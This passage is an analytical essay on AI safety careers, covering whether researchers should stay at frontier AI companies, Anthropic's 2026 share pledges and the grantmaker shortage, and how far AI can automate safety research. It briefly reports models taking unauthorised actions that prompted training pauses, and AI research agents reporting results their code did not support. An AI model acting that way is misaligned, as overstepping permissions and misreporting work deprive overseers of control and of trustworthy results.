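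Two senior colleagues who stayed supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Ishual and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* had urged people in this position to speak openly if they thought the race was unacceptable. Hubinger and Marks showed that staff could say a good deal in public and keep their jobs, at least at Anthropic.

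Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, said safety researchers who stay feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first concern is the replaceability argument. It is more persuasive for safety research than for Coxon's job, because a less conscientious replacement would do worse safety research. But it doesn't show that staying is better than joining METR, which Benton did. He thought politicians would not restrain the companies while nobody outside could see what they were doing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

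In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stayed. But he argued that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to release. He rejected each company's claim that it had to reach powerful AI before its rivals.

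Bengio also described how he had ignored warnings about his own research for years because he wanted to continue it. His account supports the worry about motivated reasoning, but he was a university professor at the time, so people can talk themselves into dangerous work even without shares or colleagues at an AI company.

Bengio had a stake in the outcome too. He had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he said it and similar groups lacked time and people. He was therefore repeating the talent-bottleneck argument, this time to people whom earlier versions had encouraged to join AI companies.

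The value of Bengio's appeal depends on how many people follow it. A large company could probably replace ten departing safety researchers with recent fellowship graduates, losing mainly experience. If most of its safety researchers left, the company would have to slow down or carry on with much weaker safety work, because graduates need years to replace senior researchers. Bengio's case is strongest if a mass departure would also cause a public scandal or persuade governments to act. Otherwise, it could remove the people most likely to notice a dangerous model.

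### Evidence about conduct and speed

The best example of one company influencing others is the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic published in 2023, which linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. But a company can easily reverse what its safety staff achieve. Anthropic later removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026).

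In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan attributes these pauses partly to the growing concern, but the incidents alone might have been enough to cause them. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, which drew still more public attention to the risk.

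None of this shows what career advice contributed. 80,000 Hours has counted the people it helped enter the field but has not published an account of which company decisions those people changed. Some signatories of the July letter may have been its readers. Without knowing which ones were, and what they would have done without its advice, nobody can credit the advice with the letter, let alone the pauses.

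The charge that safety recruitment sped up AI rests on a few plausible cases. 80,000 Hours had held up Ziegler's move to OpenAI as an example. In 2019 he was the first author of an early paper on training language models from human preferences, a technique companies later used to turn language models into popular products. His co-authors might well have done the work without him. In 2021 seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic published a safety policy before its rivals did, but it also became another competitor in the race.

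Readers of the career advice now make up too small a share of the AI companies' staff to have much effect on the pace of AI development through numbers alone. By 2021, 80,000 Hours had counted about 100 people moving towards safety research with its help, most of them not at AI companies. The July letter had more than ten times as many signatories. Any large effect more likely dates from around 2018, when the companies were small and one useful technique or group of founders could change what all of them did next.

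## 2026: Whether new money or AI researchers can relieve the shortage

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Its founders and about half its staff have promised to give away shares worth far more than donors have ever spent on AI safety. Meanwhile, AI systems were taking over some of the research that employers had struggled to hire people for. Either change could overturn Todd's 2015 claim that one more suitable worker achieves much more than a donation equal to their salary.

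### The money promised after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the shares that may go to charity and values them at several prices. The values below all use the $83 listing price.

| Shares | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge (80% of their holdings) | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable; founders can't sell most of these shares for up to a year |
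| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company) | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic's match for staff donations | $46 billion | Three shares for each one from longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |

The total is nearly $250 billion, over five times what Todd thought donors had committed to the whole of effective altruism at the height of the 2021 overhang. Hardly any of it has gone out as grants. The founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may then put them in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year. The total also depends on the share price, which fell 10 per cent from $97.17 at the first day's close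 to $87.64 at the close two sessions later.

Nobody has said how much will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its benefit fund, and said that its own safety research would continue inside the company. Anthropic's other commitments include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. The closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes that as policy spending, not charity.

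The founders and staff are more promising sources. Some have close ties to effective altruism, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that two founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed as doctoral students which charities do the most good. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. Suppose the founders and staff, with the company's match, give away 5 per cent of their $178 billion each year, and 5 per cent of that goes to AI safety. Both percentages are invented, but they would give AI safety about $445 million a year, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. So even a small share of the money could double the field's funding, if the donors keep their promises.

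### The shortage of grantmakers

Very few people are employed to decide which projects get this money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, that 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. Dividing Coefficient's $400 million among them gives about $7 million to $13 million each, before counting other funders. Hazell says grantmaking teams already pass up promising projects because they are too busy. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient, similarly says that if Coefficient isn't doing something people wish it would, it probably hasn't had time to think about it.

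If the money doubled but the number of grantmakers stayed the same, each would have twice as much to give away. They could make larger grants to organisations they already know, but this would do little for new groups or unknown researchers.

Coefficient has had trouble finding good candidates. A grantmaker who works on AI governance told the review's author that senior people in AI safety usually do more good by staying where they are. Experienced people from outside the field don't always work out, the grantmaker said, so funders often prefer someone young who shares their aims and can learn. Critics object that many governance grantmakers have never done advocacy themselves. The grantmaker replied that even advocates get little feedback on which of their actions worked, so their experience teaches them less than one might think. That may be true, but it is a reason to doubt everyone's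 judgement, including a young grantmaker's, and the person who made the argument had entered the profession early.

The teams have nonetheless grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. Both rates double a team in about nine months or less. The review's author guessed that faster growth would lower quality, though no foundation had reported this. If other teams could grow as fast, the number of grantmakers could keep up with a doubling of funds by the time the founders can sell, but a tenfold increase would be harder to match.

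New donors would help even if they judged projects no better than Coefficient does, because they could fund projects that Coefficient can't. Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and its position prevents it from funding whole categories of projects. A good project in one of those categories may be short of money however much money the field has. Anthropic's staff could also give directly to people whose work they know, much as the FTX Future Fund's regrantors did.

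### Donating or giving away other people's money

A grantmaking job looks very valuable by the arithmetic 80,000 Hours has long used. A grantmaker who distributes $10 million a year needs to make choices only 1.25 per cent better than the next candidate's to match the $125,000 that the Google engineer donates. The difference could be much larger if the job would otherwise go unfilled and good proposals would go unread. A grantmaker with poor judgement could do harm on the same scale.

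Advisers disagree about whether a newcomer can do grantmaking. 80,000 Hours tells people to become expert in a field first, and Probably Good treats grantmaking as a job people move into from other careers. But Hazell joined Coefficient straight after graduate school, and Mendel has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its technical strategy. A graduate with strong views on which safety research is worth doing should therefore apply, but would be unwise to spend years preparing only for grantmaking, since there are so few posts.

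The case for earning to give has become weaker for most people. If each doubling of funds brings the same gain, an extra dollar is worth half as much once the field's budget has doubled. Salaries have also risen. The engineer's $125,000 would have paid for one and a half researchers at the hypothetical institute of 2015, but it covers less than half of the lowest base salary METR advertised for its main research job in 2026.

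Some donors still have an advantage:

- Money given before spring 2027 reaches projects before most of Anthropic's staff can sell. As the Long-Term Future Fund found in 2023, a few months without money can cost a field researchers whom funders want to support.
- Small donors can pay for work that Coefficient won't fund. They can also support political campaigns, which Anthropic has barred its benefit fund from doing.
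- Groups that check AI companies need money from people with no stake in those companies.

Anthropic's staff can direct the most money to charity for each dollar they give. A newer employee who pledges $125,000 in shares directs $250,000 to charity, and a longer-serving one who pledges the same amount directs $500,000. This creates an awkward new argument for taking a job that speeds up AI, because the donations might seem to outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours already rejects that reasoning for seriously harmful jobs, and extra donations help less in a field that already has plenty of money.

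#### When safety groups own AI company shares

A safety group that accepts Anthropic shares acquires a financial interest in a company it may have to criticise. If it holds $20 million in shares and its tests reveal a danger that cuts the share price by a fifth, it loses $4 million, enough to pay 14 people METR's lowest advertised salary for a year. Even without falsifying anything, its researchers might delay publication to run one more test, or study a question less embarrassing to the company.

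The group can avoid this by selling donated shares the day they arrive. It would still depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's value, and it might hesitate to offend them if it needed another gift the next year. Several years of upfront cash funding would protect it better than a disclosure on its website.

An evaluator can come under pressure from a company that isn't paying it. METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised Anthropic's redactions.

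### What employers expected from automation

Donors could get round the shortage of people if AI systems did the research, because money would then buy labour directly. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to relieve the shortage less than this. AI agents were starting to write whole software features at some AI companies, but senior engineers got much more out of them than juniors did. Senior engineers notice when the code is badly designed and tell the agent what to change, while juniors often accept code that somebody has to rewrite later.

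The employers therefore expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to value research taste more, the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Most technical organisations thought Connectors, who start new research directions, would become more valuable within two years, but they were still mostly looking for Iterators, who run the experiments. A student who trained for the advertised jobs would be preparing for work that the employers expected to automate.

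These forecasts came from busy people and predate the models of 2026. By then, researchers had begun to test how well AI could do the work that the employers expected humans to keep doing.

### Tests of research judgement

METR's best-known measure rates tasks by how long they take a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it in November with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

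METR also asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, which is close to the work it could not find enough people to do. Its staff scored the designs and judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There were too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them. METR still has a reason to keep recruiting now, but the result is a poor basis for assuming that it will need the same people in 2029.

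Models did much better when someone else chose the question. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested whether models could choose good experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, so being better at programming gave a model no advantage.

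The score depended on how much computing power the experiments used, so a model that matched the human expert's result with half the computing power was rated as having twice the expert's taste. Twenty-four recruited experts attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best attempt on each problem set the standard. The best models exceeded that standard. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. At the newer rate, efficiency would increase 16-fold in a year, though the margin of error ranges from about fivefold to 130-fold.

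This is strong evidence that AI can take over the step after a research lead has set the problem, a step many people had expected humans to keep doing for longer. *rTaste* (2026), a study of earlier stages of research, points out that TasteVal gives the model its problem. Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) found the same division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

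The most direct test for AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which experienced researchers scored Claude's proposals for safety experiments. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the study kept 92 pairs on which people felt confident that one proposal was better. Another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, which, with only 92 pairs, is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

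Grantmakers choose between proposals too, so the result suggests that AI could not yet relieve the shortage of grantmakers either. People who run fellowships were also sceptical of letting AI review applications, except to reject obviously unsuitable ones. But the benchmark measures agreement with today's researchers. If they share a mistaken view of which experiments matter, a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would get a low score.

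### Faster research inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI speeds up a real research organisation, which tests on set problems don't show. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

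The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other methods give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Let *c* be the yearly growth from computing and *m* the growth from better methods. If total growth doubles and *c* stays the same, growth from better methods must rise by a factor of

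$$\frac{2(m+c)-c}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

The factor is 3 if the two sources contributed equally, and 2.5 if better methods contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which leads Cotra to a very uncertain estimate of about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

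None of this shows that safety research has sped up as much. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. Safety research may well benefit less, since much of it has no automatic test of success. For example, no program can confirm whether a model would deceive its users in a situation that has not yet arisen.

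METR's staff also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and people were still directing the work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR experiment, shows that a better model can speed up their work. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Success on this task is easy to measure, so the gain may not carry over to choosing a research agenda.

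### Whether AI replaces researchers or multiplies them

The same acceleration can make another human researcher more valuable or nearly worthless. Suppose a hypothetical institute has ten researchers and ten units of computing power. Labour and computing matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, so the institute's annual number of results is the square root of the product of researchers and computing power. AI might make each researcher ten times as productive, or it might supply the equivalent of 90 more human researchers.

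| | Results a year | Gain from one more person | Gain from one more unit of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI makes each person ten times as productive | 31.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI adds the equivalent of 90 researchers | 31.6 | 0.16 | 1.5 |

The institute's output alone does not distinguish the last two rows, although a recruit adds three times as much as before in one and a third as much in the other. If a unit of computing costs about as much as a researcher, money is nearly ten times as useful as a recruit in the last row. The institute would then be funding constrained in Todd's sense, and earning to give would make sense again.

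On the 2026 evidence, people who can choose questions and recognise bad work resemble the middle row, since AI carries out far more of their ideas, while beginners whose main skill is running experiments chosen by someone else are closer to the last row. TasteVal suggests that the boundary between these groups is moving up quickly, and METR's borderline rating for Opus 5.5 suggests that it may soon reach the design of evaluations.

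Computing power becomes more valuable in both cases, so it might run short next. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that Anthropic's experience rules out the most pessimistic version of this limit, because progress roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing. He still finds it plausible that computing will hold back progress later. A nonprofit could reach that point well before Anthropic, since it usually has far less computing power.

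The need to check AI's work may also limit research. rTaste cites studies in which AI research agents often failed to finish experiments, reported results that their code didn't support, and were poor at judging when they had enough evidence. A false result in safety research can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose four of the institute's ten people are experienced enough to check AI work, and each can check five results a year. The institute can then rely on only 20 of its 31.6 results. AI would have made the shortage of senior people worse, because another experienced person would add five reliable results, while a beginner or more computing would add none.

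### Starting to train in late 2026

In the example of the graduate choosing between a job and a five-year doctorate, the doctorate paid off if AGI was at least six and a quarter years away. If AI does most of an engineer's work after two years, so that each later year in the job is worth only a quarter as much, that threshold falls to about five years. But if AI also reduces a research lead's work to the same low value by the time the graduate qualifies, the doctorate never catches up with the job.

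So automation favours long training only if it develops judgement and judgement stays scarce. A student who expects AI to replace researchers within a few years should prefer work that is useful straight away, or a job in policy or advocacy, where persuading people and earning their trust may be harder to automate. If AI does replace researchers, donating is also a better option than it looks today, since donors could buy research by paying for computing.

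Someone who expects good researchers to become scarcer should look for a supervisor who will let them choose their own questions and then explain which choices were bad and why. With AI agents, a beginner can now run several small projects in the time one used to take, and so get this feedback more often. But such supervisors are hard to find. In the earlier growth model, the number of supervisors rises by 19 per cent a year if employers take three juniors per senior researcher, but by 11 per cent if they take one and a half. Hiring fewer beginners may save each employer money, but the field would then have fewer people to check its work in 2030.

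If checking is the bottleneck, the most useful skills are finding errors in experiments, designing tests that a model can't game, and securing the systems that run them. Experienced software engineers already have much of this knowledge. For the engineer at Google, a few months of reproducing and criticising AI-generated safety research would probably be better than a doctorate, and would also show an employer like METR whether the engineer can tell good work from bad.
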